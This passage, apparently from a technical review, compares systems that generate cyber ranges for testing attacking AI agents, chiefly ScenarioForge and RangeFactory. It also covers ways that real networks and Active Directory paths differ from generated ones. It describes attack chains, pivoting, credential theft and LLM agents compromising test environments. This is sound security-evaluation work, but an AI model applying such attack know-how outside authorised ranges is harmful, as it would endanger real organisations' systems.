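Three of the four researchers behind *AgentCyTE* later built ScenarioForge, which gives the model less to decide (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026). The model only proposes a network, by editing a file, and has no access to CORE, the containers or any remote machine. An ordinary program then decides what it can build from a catalogue of installed resources, a step that Acosta and colleagues call grounding.

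The catalogue has 294 vulnerable containers from the public collection Vulhub and 85 small programs that generate material such as credentials, configuration files and chat transcripts. The entry for a vulnerable service includes deployment instructions, the ports it uses and the files to place on it. If the model proposes a service that has no suitable entry, the program reports which part it can't build.

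For the engineering firm, the process would go as follows:

1. The program matches the portal, the document server and the database to catalogue entries that can run on the available hardware.
2. It draws a graph of what each step of the attack needs. The database step needs a password, which the document server step supplies. The program rejects the design if nothing supplies the password, or if two steps each need the other's result first.
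3. It works out the addresses, routes and firewall rules, checks them for errors and shows the user a preview. Any change the user makes goes back to the first step.
4. It puts the attack steps in an order that gives each one what it needs, then builds the networks, the services and the planted files, in that order.
5. It inspects the running network and tries the steps that it can perform automatically.

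The second step resembles CRACK's check before deployment, although ScenarioForge only matches needs with suppliers and has no general rules about attacks. ScenarioForge records where each failure occurs, so the user can tell a missing catalogue entry from a container that crashed.

The catalogue also limits each network to what somebody has already packaged. Of the 294 vulnerable containers, 97 have flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. But they are containers, so Ghanem's objection about missing Windows machines applies to them.

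### Permitted and forbidden traffic

A range with pivots depends on some connections failing. If the engineering firm's web server could connect to the database, an attacker could skip the document server. For each pivot, ScenarioForge therefore tests that the machine the attacker should pivot from can reach the target and that machines that shouldn't have access cannot.

Neither test is enough alone, as three possible states of the firm's network show.

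| State of the network | Document server to database | Web server to database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | Connects | Fails | Pass |
| Database has not started | Fails | Fails | Fault found by the permitted connection |
| Firewall rules have not loaded | Connects | Connects | Fault found by the forbidden connection |

An evaluator has to test permitted connections to detect a dead database and forbidden connections to detect a missing firewall.

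ScenarioForge tries the forbidden connection from a sample of machines, so it can miss a shortcut through a machine outside the sample, such as the administrator's laptop. It also tests each connection separately, without following an attacker's whole route from the entry point. *AgentCyTE* offers a more complete but shallower test. Every machine sends a simple signal, a ping, to every other, and the results form a table of which machines can communicate. A ping would find the laptop's connection, but a machine can answer a ping while its database is down.

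### Fifty requests

Acosta and colleagues compared ScenarioForge with a model working alone on 50 requests for networks with one to five routers and two to 15 other machines. The simplest requests required only connected machines, and harder ones added services, firewalls and vulnerable containers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the frontier model in the experiment, wrote CORE files directly at five levels of guidance, each adding to the one before. It also worked inside ScenarioForge, as did Qwen3.8, a much smaller open-weight model.

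| Condition | Networks built, of 50 | Requested details matched, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, asked for a CORE file | 4 | 88 |
| With an example of the file's structure | 28 | 136 |
| With the permitted names for machines and services | 38 | 139 |
| With the terms for firewall rules | 38 | 146 |
| With guidance on container images | 41 | 147 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ScenarioForge | 50 | 160 |
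| Qwen3.8 in ScenarioForge | 50 | 160 |

The low score in the first row reflects unfamiliarity with the file format more than a lack of knowledge about networks. CORE loaded 35 of the files at that level but found no machines in them. Adding a single example of the format produced the largest improvement in the table.

Besides its catalogue, ScenarioForge could validate and repair its drafts, while the model working alone received no error messages and had no chance to correct its files. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 13 times as many tokens inside the framework as it did alone with full guidance. When it worked alone with full guidance, all nine failures were files that CORE rejected, the kind of error that feedback might fix. Feedback made a large difference in the cloud experiments, though in *AgentCyTE* it often failed with older models and CORE files. A sixth level, with error messages but no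 catalogue, would have shown how much of the gap was due to grounding.

GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the 50 requests and the expected answers, which Acosta and colleagues fixed before the tests began. This gives the framework no obvious advantage over direct generation, since both used the same model. The requests are unusually explicit. Each states the exact number of routers and other machines, and these counts make up 100 of the 160 details scored. Named services make up another 24. A separate component of ScenarioForge turns explicit counts and named services into fixed constraints, so the language model has little chance to get them wrong. This may be why the small model did as well as the large one. The result doesn't show that the two models would do equally well with a vague request, such as one for a typical engineering firm.

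Counting a network as "built" is also a weak test, because CORE reads the file and creates the layout but leaves every machine switched off. Acosta and colleagues started the 100 networks made with ScenarioForge, waited 60 seconds and inspected them. On the first attempt, 46 of the 50 networks by Qwen3.8 and 47 of the 50 by GPT-5.6 Sol passed. One of the seven failures passed when they repeated it unchanged. The other six passed only after they replaced some containers with ones that had already run on the same type of processor. ScenarioForge is supposed to reject containers that don't suit the hardware, so the catalogue entries probably lacked some of the information it needed. Nobody started the networks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote alone, so it is unknown how many of those 41 would have run.

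### 226 networks that all started

Acosta and colleagues also released a separate set of 226 scenarios with 867 attack steps in total. Each scenario has 5 to 27 machines, including routers. All 226 passed every deployment check, taking between 74 seconds and 12 minutes each.

The 226 scenarios were variations on 30 designs, and every resource came from a catalogue that the researchers had already validated. They had removed ten entries that needed outside online services and fixed faults in CORE, including errors in how containers started. If the scenarios had been a random sample of what ScenarioForge can produce, their perfect record would put the failure rate below about 1.3%, with 95% confidence. Because they weren't, the record is good evidence that working parts still start when ScenarioForge combines them in new ways, but weaker evidence that a newly added container will start.

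The checks don't compare the networks with those of real organisations. The background traffic, for example, consists of generated bytes with markers that make them look like pictures, sound or text. Only 42 of the 226 scenarios test pivoting, by requiring the attacker to carry out a step from another machine. Those 42 scenarios contain 54 such requirements, 13 of which specify a vulnerable host as the machine to pivot from.

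The larger gap is in the attack steps. ScenarioForge can automatically carry out some of the steps that use its own generated challenges, such as fetching a file from a web page or logging in over SSH. The other 457 steps, just over half, depend on a vulnerability. For these, ScenarioForge checks that the container is running, the port is open and the planted files are in place, which would not reveal a blocked return connection. It then leaves the attack to a person or another program.

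Jiang and colleagues set a stricter test for RangeFactory, which accepts a network only after an attack has succeeded from end to end. ScenarioForge's deployment checks do not include such an attack, although 181 of its 226 scenarios contain at least one vulnerability step.

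## Composition experiments: why parts that work separately fail together

Most publicly available vulnerable software comes packaged to run alone. Vulhub, the collection behind ScenarioForge's containers and some of RangeFactory's, lets a person with no knowledge of container software start a vulnerable program with two commands. They can then attack it from the same computer with whatever tools they like. The target's replies reach them, and no other container needs the same port or folder.

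Nobody writes these conditions down, because a container running alone always meets them. A range designer who moves the container behind a firewall, two pivots away from the attacker, may remove several of them without noticing. Starting many containers together can also cause faults that don't occur when each runs alone. Acosta and colleagues had to change how CORE isolated groups of containers, because the original arrangement could make them collide or leave their storage empty.

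Software engineers ran into the same problem three decades ago. *Architectural Mismatch* (Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom, 1995) describes how a team built a design tool from four existing pieces of software, including a database and a toolkit for graphical interfaces, all of which other projects had used successfully. The team expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years, and the tool was slow and hard to maintain. The pieces had seemed to run without trouble in early tests, but they needed major changes once the team combined them. One of the most serious problems came from conflicting assumptions about which piece controlled the order of events in the program.

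Garlan and colleagues traced nearly all their difficulties to assumptions built into each part about the rest of the system. These assumptions were almost always implicit, which made them very hard to analyse before building the system. The parts of a cyber range must run properly and must also break in a particular way when someone attacks them from a particular machine. A normal health check doesn't test whether they break as intended.

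### What one step gives and the next one needs

In the engineering firm, the attacker logs in to the document server with the old maintenance account and reads the database password from a settings file. Suppose only the document program's account can open that file. The attacker can still run commands, but only as the maintenance account, so they can't read the password. This is a capability mismatch, because the login gives the attacker less than the next step needs. The mismatch would not show up under the four rules in the formal model, because Rule 4 lets anyone who can run commands on a machine learn every password stored there.

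Now suppose the attacker can open the file, but the web server is a slim container without a program for remote logins. The firewall forces the attacker to log in to the document server from the web server, and the range has no internet access, so the attacker can't download the program. The capabilities match, but a runtime condition fails. The designer missed this problem when testing the document server alone because the attacker's own machine supplied the login program.

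A capability mismatch usually blocks the planted path for every attacker, but a skilled attacker might get around a failed runtime condition by copying a login program to the web server or relaying the connection through it. One agent could therefore solve a network that another cannot.

*Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), a survey, describes an early approach to matching capabilities called the requires/provides model, which represented each attack by the capabilities it needed and the ones it supplied. This helped researchers discover new combinations of attacks. The main criticism was that the model left out conditions that related attacks have to meet. Runtime conditions leave a similar gap in a range.

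A designer can't reliably infer capabilities from the type of vulnerability either. *ChainAgent* (2026) examined 386 attack chains in web applications and found that the same type often gives different capabilities depending on how the attacker uses it.

### Attacking each environment alone

Skandylas and Asplund rely on an author to declare what an attacker needs to exploit each vulnerability and what the attacker gains. RangeFactory, Jiang and colleagues' system, determines this by carrying out the attack. It started with 257 vulnerable environments from two collections, Vulhub and CVE-Factory. Each offers a network service with a known vulnerability, and a program can confirm over the network whether an attack on it has worked.

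An agent attacks each environment individually, using public material on how to reproduce its flaw. This agent and the others that build the ranges all run on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A separate verifier checks an objective that the agent can't see. If the flaw lets an attacker read files, for example, the objective can be a marker in a file.

The attack succeeded in 239 of the 257 environments, or 93%. The other 18 had missing files or gave unstable results, which is common with old packages. *NICE* (2026), which proposes a standard way to record how to reproduce a vulnerability, notes that the images and setup instructions for teaching labs tend to drift and break.

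A second agent then uses the compromised machine to find out what else the attacker can do. RangeFactory recognises six capabilities:

- running commands
- reading files
- writing files
- connecting to other machines from the compromised one
- obtaining a stored credential
- logging in with a credential

The agent tests each relevant capability directly. To test connections, for example, it makes the compromised machine contact a chosen address.

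RangeFactory stores the results in a record with four parts: what the attack requires, what it gives, a guide to the attack that worked, and the files the attack uses. The guide includes any tools or return connections the attack needed. It has placeholders instead of the original addresses, so another agent can follow it in a different network.

Each capability in the record is labeled verified if a test confirmed it, inferred if an agent concluded it without completing a test, or declared if it comes only from documentation. RangeFactory uses only verified capabilities to join environments. The capabilities that Skandylas and Asplund's generator uses would count as declared.

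The record also lists the account that each capability applies to. This would reveal the problem with the firm's settings file, because the record would show that the attacker's commands run as the maintenance account.

### Filling the slots in order

An agent produced five templates from public descriptions of company networks. Each has three layers, much like the engineering firm's network, with one slot for a vulnerable environment in each layer. RangeFactory can surround the three vulnerable machines in each template with any of four sets of background hosts, which makes 20 configurations.

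The program fills the slots in the order an attacker would reach them. After each choice, it updates its description of the attacker's position, which covers the machines the attacker controls, what the attacker can do on them, the credentials the attacker holds and the services the attacker can reach. Under fixed rules, an attacker who can run commands on a machine can also read the files the account has permission to read and connect to the networks the template allows. The rules don't assume that the attacker has found any credentials.

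For a slot *s*, an environment *a* and the attacker's position so far, Σ, the program applies this test:

```
Compatible(s, a, Σ)  =  V(a)  and  S(s, a)  and  D(s, Σ)
                        and  Σ satisfies P(a, s)
                        and  O(s, a)  and  U(s, a)
```

All six terms must be true. The table applies them to the document server's slot, assuming the designer has left the choice of software open.

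| Term | Meaning | At the engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| V | An agent has successfully attacked this environment alone | The document software has a verified record |
| S | The service suits the slot | The software is a document service, not a mail server |
| D | The program has filled the earlier slots | The web server already has its vulnerable portal |
| P | The attacker has the capabilities, account, credentials and network position that the attack requires | The attacker can connect to the document server from the web server |
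| O | The compromise gives what the slot has to supply | The attacker can obtain the database password |
| U | The attack meets the runtime conditions that the program can check in advance | The attack files can be placed where the attack needs them, and the firewall allows its traffic |

Missing information counts against an environment. If a slot must supply a credential and no test has confirmed that the attacker can get one, the program rejects the environment, even though the attack might have worked. When no environment fits a slot, the program goes back and changes an earlier choice.

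Testing every combination would be impractical. The 239 environments can fill three slots in about 13.5 million ways, counting different orders separately. RangeFactory took an average of 16.2 minutes to deploy a candidate network and complete the first round of checks and attack. At that rate, one worker would take more than 400 years to try every combination in a single template.

RangeFactory examined 23,789 proposals, rejected 21,949 and kept 1,840 candidate networks. Jiang and colleagues call this a thirteenfold reduction in deployments, but their proposals include partial as well as complete fillings of the slots. Nobody would deploy a network with an empty slot, so the ratio doesn't show how many complete networks the matching eliminated.

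### Attacking the whole network

RangeFactory deploys each candidate and checks that the machines and services are running. It also checks that every machine the attacker should control can connect to the next target. An agent then has 300 turns and one hour to attack the network from the entry point, using the guides. It has to adapt each guide because the attack may now start from a compromised server instead of the attacker's own machine. The verifier checks the hidden objectives on the three machines in order. RangeFactory accepts the network only if the agent completes them all.

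This final attack can reveal a condition that didn't matter when the environment ran alone. Jiang and colleagues give a fictional example in which a second attack's behaviour conflicts with the route from the first compromised machine. The services run, the machines can connect and the capabilities match, but the agent can't complete the second compromise.

Fourteen years after their first article, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009), in a second *Architectural Mismatch*, divided the remedies for such problems into prevention, detection and repair. They noted that developers can easily see a mismatch in a running system, but that seeing it doesn't explain or correct it. RangeFactory therefore has another agent read the log of a failed attack and look for the cause. What happens next depends on its diagnosis:

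- If the infrastructure failed, RangeFactory repeats the run.
- If the network seems sound and the attacking agent stopped too early or made mistakes, RangeFactory returns the diagnosis to that agent for another attempt.
- If two parts conflict in a way that RangeFactory can reproduce, it discards the network and records the conflict for later batches.
- If the cause is unclear, it discards the network without recording a conflict.

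RangeFactory prevents some mismatches by matching records and detects others by attacking the network. It discards faulty candidates rather than repairing them, which makes sense when millions of other combinations are available. An organisation that has spent months designing a single range would have to find and fix the fault.

The final attack succeeded in 1,148 of the 1,840 candidates, or 62.4%. The first round took about 26 minutes of worker time per accepted range, including time spent on rejected candidates. The accepted ranges use 213 of the 239 environments, so RangeFactory's results don't come from repeating a few reliable ones.

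There are far fewer distinct attack chains than ranges. The 1,840 candidate ranges consisted of 460 chains, each placed in four networks with different background hosts. The 1,148 accepted ranges are 287 of those chains in all four networks. An evaluator who wants different attacks has 287 to use, while one who wants to measure the effect of background hosts can use all 1,148 ranges.

These round numbers also make the acceptance rate harder to interpret. The agent often needed a second attempt, so one would expect it to solve some chains in only two or three of their four networks, but the total includes no such incomplete groups. Either all four results matched in each of the 460 groups, or the count treats each group as a unit. If the researchers dropped incomplete groups, 62.4% would understate how many individual networks the agent solved.

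### Four ways to choose the parts

Jiang and colleagues tested how much each kind of information helps. They used four methods to fill the same templates from the same library, with 200 proposed networks per method. Every method had the same budget for deployment and attack.

Random binding used no information about what the vulnerabilities do. Metadata matching used published vulnerability and service descriptions. Capability matching used the capabilities observed in the attacks on separate environments. Full matching also used the runtime conditions recorded during those attacks.

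| Method | Deployed, of 200 | Solved, of 200 | Share of deployed networks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random binding | 177 (88.5%) | 8 (4.0%) | 4.5% |
| Metadata matching | 182 (91.0%) | 27 (13.5%) | 14.8% |
| Capability matching | 188 (94.0%) | 87 (43.5%) | 46.3% |
| Full matching | 190 (95.0%) | 120 (60.0%) | 63.2% |

The share of networks that deployed rose by only 6.5 percentage points from the worst method to the best, while the share that the agent solved rose by 56 points. A designer who checked only deployment would think that random binding worked almost as well as full matching, even though 169 of the 177 random networks that passed the deployment test had no demonstrated attack path.

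The largest improvement, 30 points, came from replacing published descriptions with capabilities that an agent had tested. A description may correctly state that a flaw lets an attacker run commands but omit which account runs them. In the engineering firm, that detail can determine whether the attacker gets the database password.

Recorded runtime conditions added another 16.5 points. This looks like a real improvement, but with 200 networks per method its size is uncertain. If the networks are independent samples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 points.

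Better matching mainly reduces the number of networks a designer has to try before finding a solvable one. At the rates in the experiment, a designer would have to try about 25 networks with random binding, but fewer than two with full matching. If each attempt took the average of 16.2 minutes, the search would take nearly seven hours with random binding and 27 minutes with full matching. The final attack provides the evidence that a particular network is solvable, including the eight solvable networks that random binding produced.

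The experiment counts only the networks that each method proposed, so it doesn't show how many solvable networks the stricter methods rejected. A rule that accepted only a few very similar chains could score well on this test and still produce a poor set of ranges. RangeFactory reduces this risk by favouring environments and background services that it has used less often, but it is unknown how often it mistakenly rejects solvable networks before deployment.

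The results also show that ScenarioForge's perfect deployment record doesn't guarantee that its networks are solvable. In RangeFactory's experiment, deployment rates were near 90%, but almost no networks were solvable. The 4% figure doesn't apply to ScenarioForge, though, because it doesn't combine its attack steps at random.

### Seventy networks without a demonstrated path

With full matching, the agent never solved 70 of the networks that deployed. Deployment checks alone would have accepted all 70. The agent's failure doesn't mean that all of them were broken.

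The agent solved 89 of the 190 deployed networks on its first attempt. Jiang and colleagues attributed 77 of the 101 failures to the way the agent carried out the attack. When the agent tried again with a diagnosis of what went wrong, it solved 31 more, bringing the total to 120. With 100 extra turns but no diagnosis, it solved only 14 more, so much of the benefit came from the diagnosis.

After the guided retries, 70 networks remained unsolved, including 46 of the 77 execution failures. The researchers report identifying 24 conflicts between parts, which matches the number of other unsolved networks, so those networks are probably the ones with the conflicts. If so, about a third of the unsolved networks had a known conflict. The rest may have had an undiscovered conflict, or the attack may have been too difficult for this agent.

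The agent succeeded in 120 of the 190 deployed networks and failed in the other 37%, but the identified conflicts affected only about 13% of the 190. The failure rate is therefore only weak evidence of how often compatible parts conflict after deployment.

Adding identified conflicts to RangeFactory's records reduced how often they recurred. Of 24 conflicts, 21 appeared again in a later batch without those additions, compared with eight when they were included. When a failed attack reveals an unstated assumption, the program can check it as a condition next time. But because eight conflicts still recurred, the final attack is necessary even for conflicts already in the records.

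### Longer chains

Small problems between neighbouring machines can make long attack chains rare. A link is the transition from one compromised machine to the next. If each link works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *k* links work is *pᵏ*.

A three-machine chain has two links. If each works one time in five, the probability that both work is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which happens to match the result for random binding. This calculation is an illustration, not a model from Jiang and colleagues, and it assumes that the network deploys and the first attack works.

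The same calculation gives a rough idea of what might happen with more machines. The first two columns of numbers below come from treating each method's success rate as the result of two equally reliable links. The last two columns extend the chain to more links.

| Method | Observed success with two links | Implied success per link | Five links | Ten links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random binding | 4.0% | 20% | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |
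| Metadata matching | 13.5% | 37% | 0.7% | Below 0.01% |
| Capability matching | 43.5% | 66% | 12% | 1.6% |
| Full matching | 60.0% | 77% | 28% | 7.8% |

Under these assumptions, even full matching would produce a solvable ten-link chain less than one time in twelve. A designer would need to discard many networks, improve the matching or repair the conflicts.

Real links aren't independent. If several containers come from the same base image and lack the same tool, their links tend to fail together. More long chains would then survive than the table suggests, because the failures would be concentrated in fewer networks. Other effects could make long chains less reliable. For example, an attacker may have to relay traffic through every compromised machine, so a weak connection early in the chain can interrupt several later steps.

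The experiment tested only straight chains of three machines, although RangeFactory's format can also describe longer chains and chains with branches. The 60% success rate doesn't establish how well the method would work on longer chains.

### Checking the accepted ranges

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a match between records, but it doesn't prove that the range works exactly as its designer intended. Jiang and colleagues therefore examined a random sample of 150 accepted ranges. The vulnerability behaved as it had in its original environment in 146 of them (97.3%), and the recorded requirements and capabilities matched what happened during the attack in 142 (94.7%).

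The agent had solved all 150 ranges, including the eight whose records didn't match, so a range can be solvable even though its explanation is partly wrong. If the sample is representative, about 60 of the 1,148 accepted ranges have such an error. These errors matter mainly to evaluators who use the records to explain which capability a failed agent lacked, rather than to those who only want to know whether an agent reached the objective.

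The final attack also doesn't rule out a shortcut. RangeFactory checks the connections that the planted path needs, but its published list of checks doesn't include tests for forbidden connections, which ScenarioForge has. A shortcut would also distort the score because the benchmark counts objectives in order. An agent that went straight from the web server to the database would get credit only for the web server, despite reaching the final target.

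The validating agent also has a guide to each attack, which an ordinary attacker lacks, so it doesn't have to work out which vulnerability to use. Its success shows that the steps can work in the deployed network, but not that an agent without the guides could discover everything it needs.

### Selection by the validating agent

RangeFactory keeps only networks that one particular agent can solve with these guides and this budget. This filters out many broken networks, but also sound ones that are too difficult for the agent. The accepted ranges are therefore a biased sample of the solvable ones.

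Testing rejected networks with a second model, Kimi-K3, gives a rough measure of this effect. With the same guides, tools and budget as the first model, Kimi-K3 solved 12 of 150 rejected networks, or 8% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 13.5%). At that rate, it could recover about 55 of the 692 rejected candidates (plausibly 32 to 93), which would raise the acceptance rate from about 62% to 65%.

This estimate covers only the solvable networks that one other model can recover from the rejections. Another model, a person, or the same model with a longer time limit might recover more.

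The selection is small, but it may still matter because the missing ranges probably include some of the hardest solvable ones. Without them, very capable agents could look more alike than they are. An evaluator could reduce this problem by retrying the rejected networks whenever a stronger model became available.

Selection could also favour DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that did the validating. But it came third out of four models in a later test without guides, so its role in building the ranges gave it no obvious advantage. A smaller advantage is still possible, because nobody knows how it would have ranked on a sample selected by another model.

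The evidence covers a narrow kind of network, since all the accepted ranges use Linux containers and known software vulnerabilities, with one vulnerable machine in each of three layers. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to Windows domains, which manage accounts and permissions across a company's computers, or to cloud identity systems. Those systems add dependencies that the six capabilities may not describe well. For example, one account may have different permissions on hundreds of machines, and a change to a central server may affect them all. The compatibility test also doesn't check whether names, dates and the purposes of the machines agree across the network, so an accepted range can have a working attack chain even when these details contradict each other.

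## Measurements of real networks: what generated organisations lack

RangeFactory can accept a range in which the planted path works but the surrounding organisation makes no sense. How much this matters depends on what real organisations look like. Companies keep full descriptions of their networks secret because they would help attackers, so range designers have to work from partial information.

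| Source | What it records | What it misses | Which organisations it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on authorised intrusions | The weaknesses and clues that a human team used | Most of what the team never touched | Organisations that asked for a test |
| Analyses of company directories | Accounts, groups, permissions and some logins | Documents, logs and most software | Mainly customers of security companies |
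| Internet scans | Services that answer from outside | Everything behind the firewall | Anyone with an exposed device, including households |

A designer also has to compare how often weaknesses occur together, not only how often each one occurs. Suppose half of all small firms have an old maintenance account with a factory password, and half keep a database password in a settings file. A generator that puts each weakness into half of its networks independently matches both figures. But if the same firms make both mistakes, half of real firms have the combination that the engineering firm's attack chain requires, compared with a quarter of the generated ones.

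### What authorised intruders found

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sends teams to attack organisations at their request. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes about three months inside one critical-infrastructure organisation. The team's phishing emails failed, but it found a web shell, a small program for running commands on a web server. An earlier security test had probably left it behind, and the defenders didn't know it was there. From that server, the team could read a shared drive holding the home folders of hundreds of users, because somebody had relaxed a default restriction for a few legacy systems. The folders contained 61 private keys for logging in to other machines.

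Much of what helped the team was ordinary information rather than vulnerabilities. The name of a certificate file suggested which server it belonged to. A shared prefix in computer names identified the administrators' workstations, and staff records let the team match job roles to machines. Some accounts appeared to have passwords in their description fields, where any user could read them. A generator that names its machines host-1 to host-40 would leave out clues like these, and its ranges could still pass RangeFactory's final attack.

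The team also never found a route to the subnet with the industrial control devices. It spent several weeks watching compromised workstations in the hope that somebody would connect them to a more sensitive network, without success. If every machine in a range leads to further access, the range doesn't test whether an agent can abandon an approach that isn't working.

These reports are a poor guide to how common any finding is, because the organisations volunteered and each report mostly describes the routes that one team took. In August 2026, CISA published two more assessments. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers gained full control of the Windows domain in both organisations. These results don't amount to a 100% success rate, because according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical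 Infrastructure*, the stronger organisation stopped the first intrusion. The test then continued on the assumption that an attacker had already got in.

Reports on larger samples don't show which weaknesses occurred together in the same organisation. CISA (2024) condensed 143 assessments into a sample attack path with representative weaknesses. A range copied from that path would contain common weaknesses, but perhaps in a combination that none of the 143 organisations had.

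### Paths through Active Directory

Active Directory is the central database of accounts and permissions in most Windows networks. It has a record for each user, computer and group, and a person's groups determine much of what they can do. Members of the Domain Admins group control everything in the directory.

An attack path through a directory need not involve a software flaw. Suppose the engineering firm uses Active Directory, and the administrator logs in to an engineer's laptop to install a printer. During that session, the laptop's memory holds the administrator's credentials. An attacker who already controls the laptop can steal them and act as the administrator. A review of permissions would show nothing wrong, since the engineer has no special access. BloodHound, a program from the security company SpecterOps, finds such paths by representing accounts, computers, permissions and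 logins as one graph.

Real directories vary widely in how many of these paths they contain. In the one university directory that *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen) used for comparison, about 0.02% of ordinary users, or roughly six out of 30,000, had a path to Domain Admins. By contrast, *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (SpecterOps, 2025) describes organisations where every ordinary user was an administrator of every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because nobody used the access.

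An agent starting from a random account at the university would almost never have a path to Domain Admins. In the organisations that SpecterOps describes, it would control every workstation from the start and could steal a more powerful account from one of them. Both results would be realistic, so a designer has to decide which kind of organisation a range represents and report that choice with the score. Verizon's annual report on data breaches may provide evidence on how common each kind is. The 2026 edition was the first to apply attack graphs to real organisations, according to *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in* (Fruge, 2026).

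Many directories also connect to cloud services. Cyber Defense Magazine reports that SpecterOps sampled directories at random and found privileged roles synchronised with the cloud in all of them, against Microsoft's advice. In 70%, ordinary local accounts also held top-level cloud roles. SpecterOps sells software for finding such problems, and if it sampled its own customers, they may not be typical. A range made only of Linux containers has none of these connections.

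### Six kinds of inconsistency

A range can contradict itself in ways that leave the planted path intact. The engineering firm could have any of these faults.

| Kind | Example at the engineering firm |
|---|---|
| Software and operating system | The document server runs Linux, but its start-up list includes a program that exists only for Windows |
| Names and addresses | A backup file on the document server names a fourth server that never existed |
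| Accounts and groups | Only members of a certain group may open the cost forms that three people use every day, and the group is empty |
| Dates and patch levels | The web server installed an update two months before its maker released it |
| Business purpose | The project folders of a firm that designs bridges contain hospital referral letters |
| Traces of use | Twenty-eight engineers supposedly save drawings every day, but a single account created all the files in the same minute |

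None of these faults changes the nine facts behind the firm's attack chain or creates a capability or runtime mismatch, so RangeFactory's final attack would succeed despite them. An agent without a guide to the attack might spend an hour looking for the fourth server. It might also notice that a few files have believable dates and owners while the rest are filler, and go straight to the planted path. Such faults can therefore lower or raise a score, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone.

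Real networks are inconsistent too. CISA's team found live machines that had no name in the organisation's address book, although they returned their names when queried directly. Cyber Security News reports that defenders in one of the 2026 assessments dismissed a genuine alert because they couldn't work out who owned the server.

Unlike a generated contradiction, a real one usually has a history. If the engineering firm once had a fourth server and retired it, there would be traces of it beyond the backup file. The firewall might still have a rule for the server's address, a service account might still bear its name, and all these records would stop changing at about the same date. When a generator invents a name for a single file, nothing else on the network refers to it. A designer could get closer to the real pattern by generating a past for the organisation, in which the firm installs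 a server, people use it, and the administrator later removes it but forgets a few records.

The median time organisations take to install a security patch has risen from 32 days to 43, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Configuration mistakes last longer. In a passage about outside suppliers, Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took close to eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in the sample. A range that copies every machine from one image on one day has neither the uneven patching nor the old mistakes.

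Generators can easily get passwords wrong too. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* quotes an executive who interprets the same Verizon data as showing that fewer than 1% of directory accounts failed a complexity check, while 4% used passwords that had already appeared in known leaks. A generator that plants short, simple passwords imitates the rarer mistake. The more common mistake is using a leaked password that looks strong, which an attacker finds by comparing accounts with a list of leaked credentials.

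### Services drawn from internet scans

C-CyberBattleSim, whose code builds on Microsoft's attack simulator CyberBattleSim, takes its services from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices that records which services answer at each address. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Scenario Generation*, the program creates a network of 10 to 100 machines by default and gives each machine one to three services. It picks a version of each service according to how many devices run that version, checks that the service can run on the machine's operating system, and looks up its known vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database.

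The operating-system check prevents the first fault in the table. The weighting is a weaker imitation of reality than it appears, because a service's weight isn't its device count but one plus the logarithm of the count:

```
weight = 1 + log(device count)
```

With natural logarithms, a service on a million devices has a weight of 14.8, and one on a thousand devices has a weight of 7.9. The first is a thousand times as common on the internet but less than twice as likely to appear in a generated network. This gives agents more variety to learn from, but it also makes rare services far more common than they are in the data. The documentation claims that the method aligns scenarios with real distributions, but this is true only of how services rank by frequency.

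The program also chooses services without regard to what else the machine runs. Its two stated rules wouldn't prevent one host from receiving two competing mail servers. They don't relate software versions across machines either. At the engineering firm, a single administrator looks after all three servers, so their software is probably out of date by similar amounts. Independent draws could give one server last month's version and another a version from ten years ago.

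Shodan could in principle help with combinations, since a scan can show which services share an address. It can't show much about the firm's document server or database, because neither accepts connections from the internet. Using device counts for internal machines assumes that companies run the same software behind the firewall as in front of it. The documentation reports no test of this assumption and no comparison of a generated network with a real one.

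### Synthetic directories

Researchers who study attacks on Active Directory rarely have a real directory to work with. Most have used the generators DBCreator and ADSimulator, which assign permissions largely at random. ADSynth instead starts with the rules administrators are supposed to follow, then adds violations of some of them.

The rules come from Microsoft's tier model, which divides accounts and machines by how much damage their loss would cause. At the engineering firm, the administrator's account and the server that runs the directory would be in the top tier, the three business servers in the next, and the staff laptops at the bottom. Administrators may control their own tier and those below. But nobody should log in to a lower-tier machine with a higher-tier account, as the administrator who installed the printer did, because an attacker on that machine could steal the account.

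ADSynth first creates a directory's departments, groups, users and computers in tiers, and then adds the permissions and logins that the rules allow. Finally, it adds violations, which are either logins by privileged users on lower-tier machines or permissions that let ordinary users control higher-tier ones. The person running it chooses how many of each to include. ADSynth takes 21 seconds to generate a directory of 100,000 objects, compared with 31 minutes for ADSimulator.

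Nguyen and colleagues compared directories of this size with the university's. The table gives the results for ADSynth's "secure" setting, which has few violations.

| Measure | University | ADSynth, secure | Older generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (share of possible links that exist) | 0.00008 | 0.00012 | Notably higher |
| Most logins for any one user | About 20 | About 20 | Varies |
| Shortest paths to Domain Admins that pass through the busiest object | Similar to ADSynth | Over 80% | 20–40% |
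| Links to remove to eliminate all shortest attack paths | Similar to ADSynth | 29 | About 600 (ADSimulator) |

The last two rows matter most for a range. Nearly all the shortest attack paths in the university's directory pass through a few objects, while random permissions create hundreds of alternative routes. A directory from an older generator is probably easier to attack, because an agent can miss many routes and still find one.

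Density is less certain, because the published figures for the university are inconsistent. Its directory had 100,000 objects and 1.2 million links, which gives a density of 0.00012. That matches the density published for ADSynth's network, not the one published for the university. The directory may have had about 122,000 objects, or one of the figures may be wrong.

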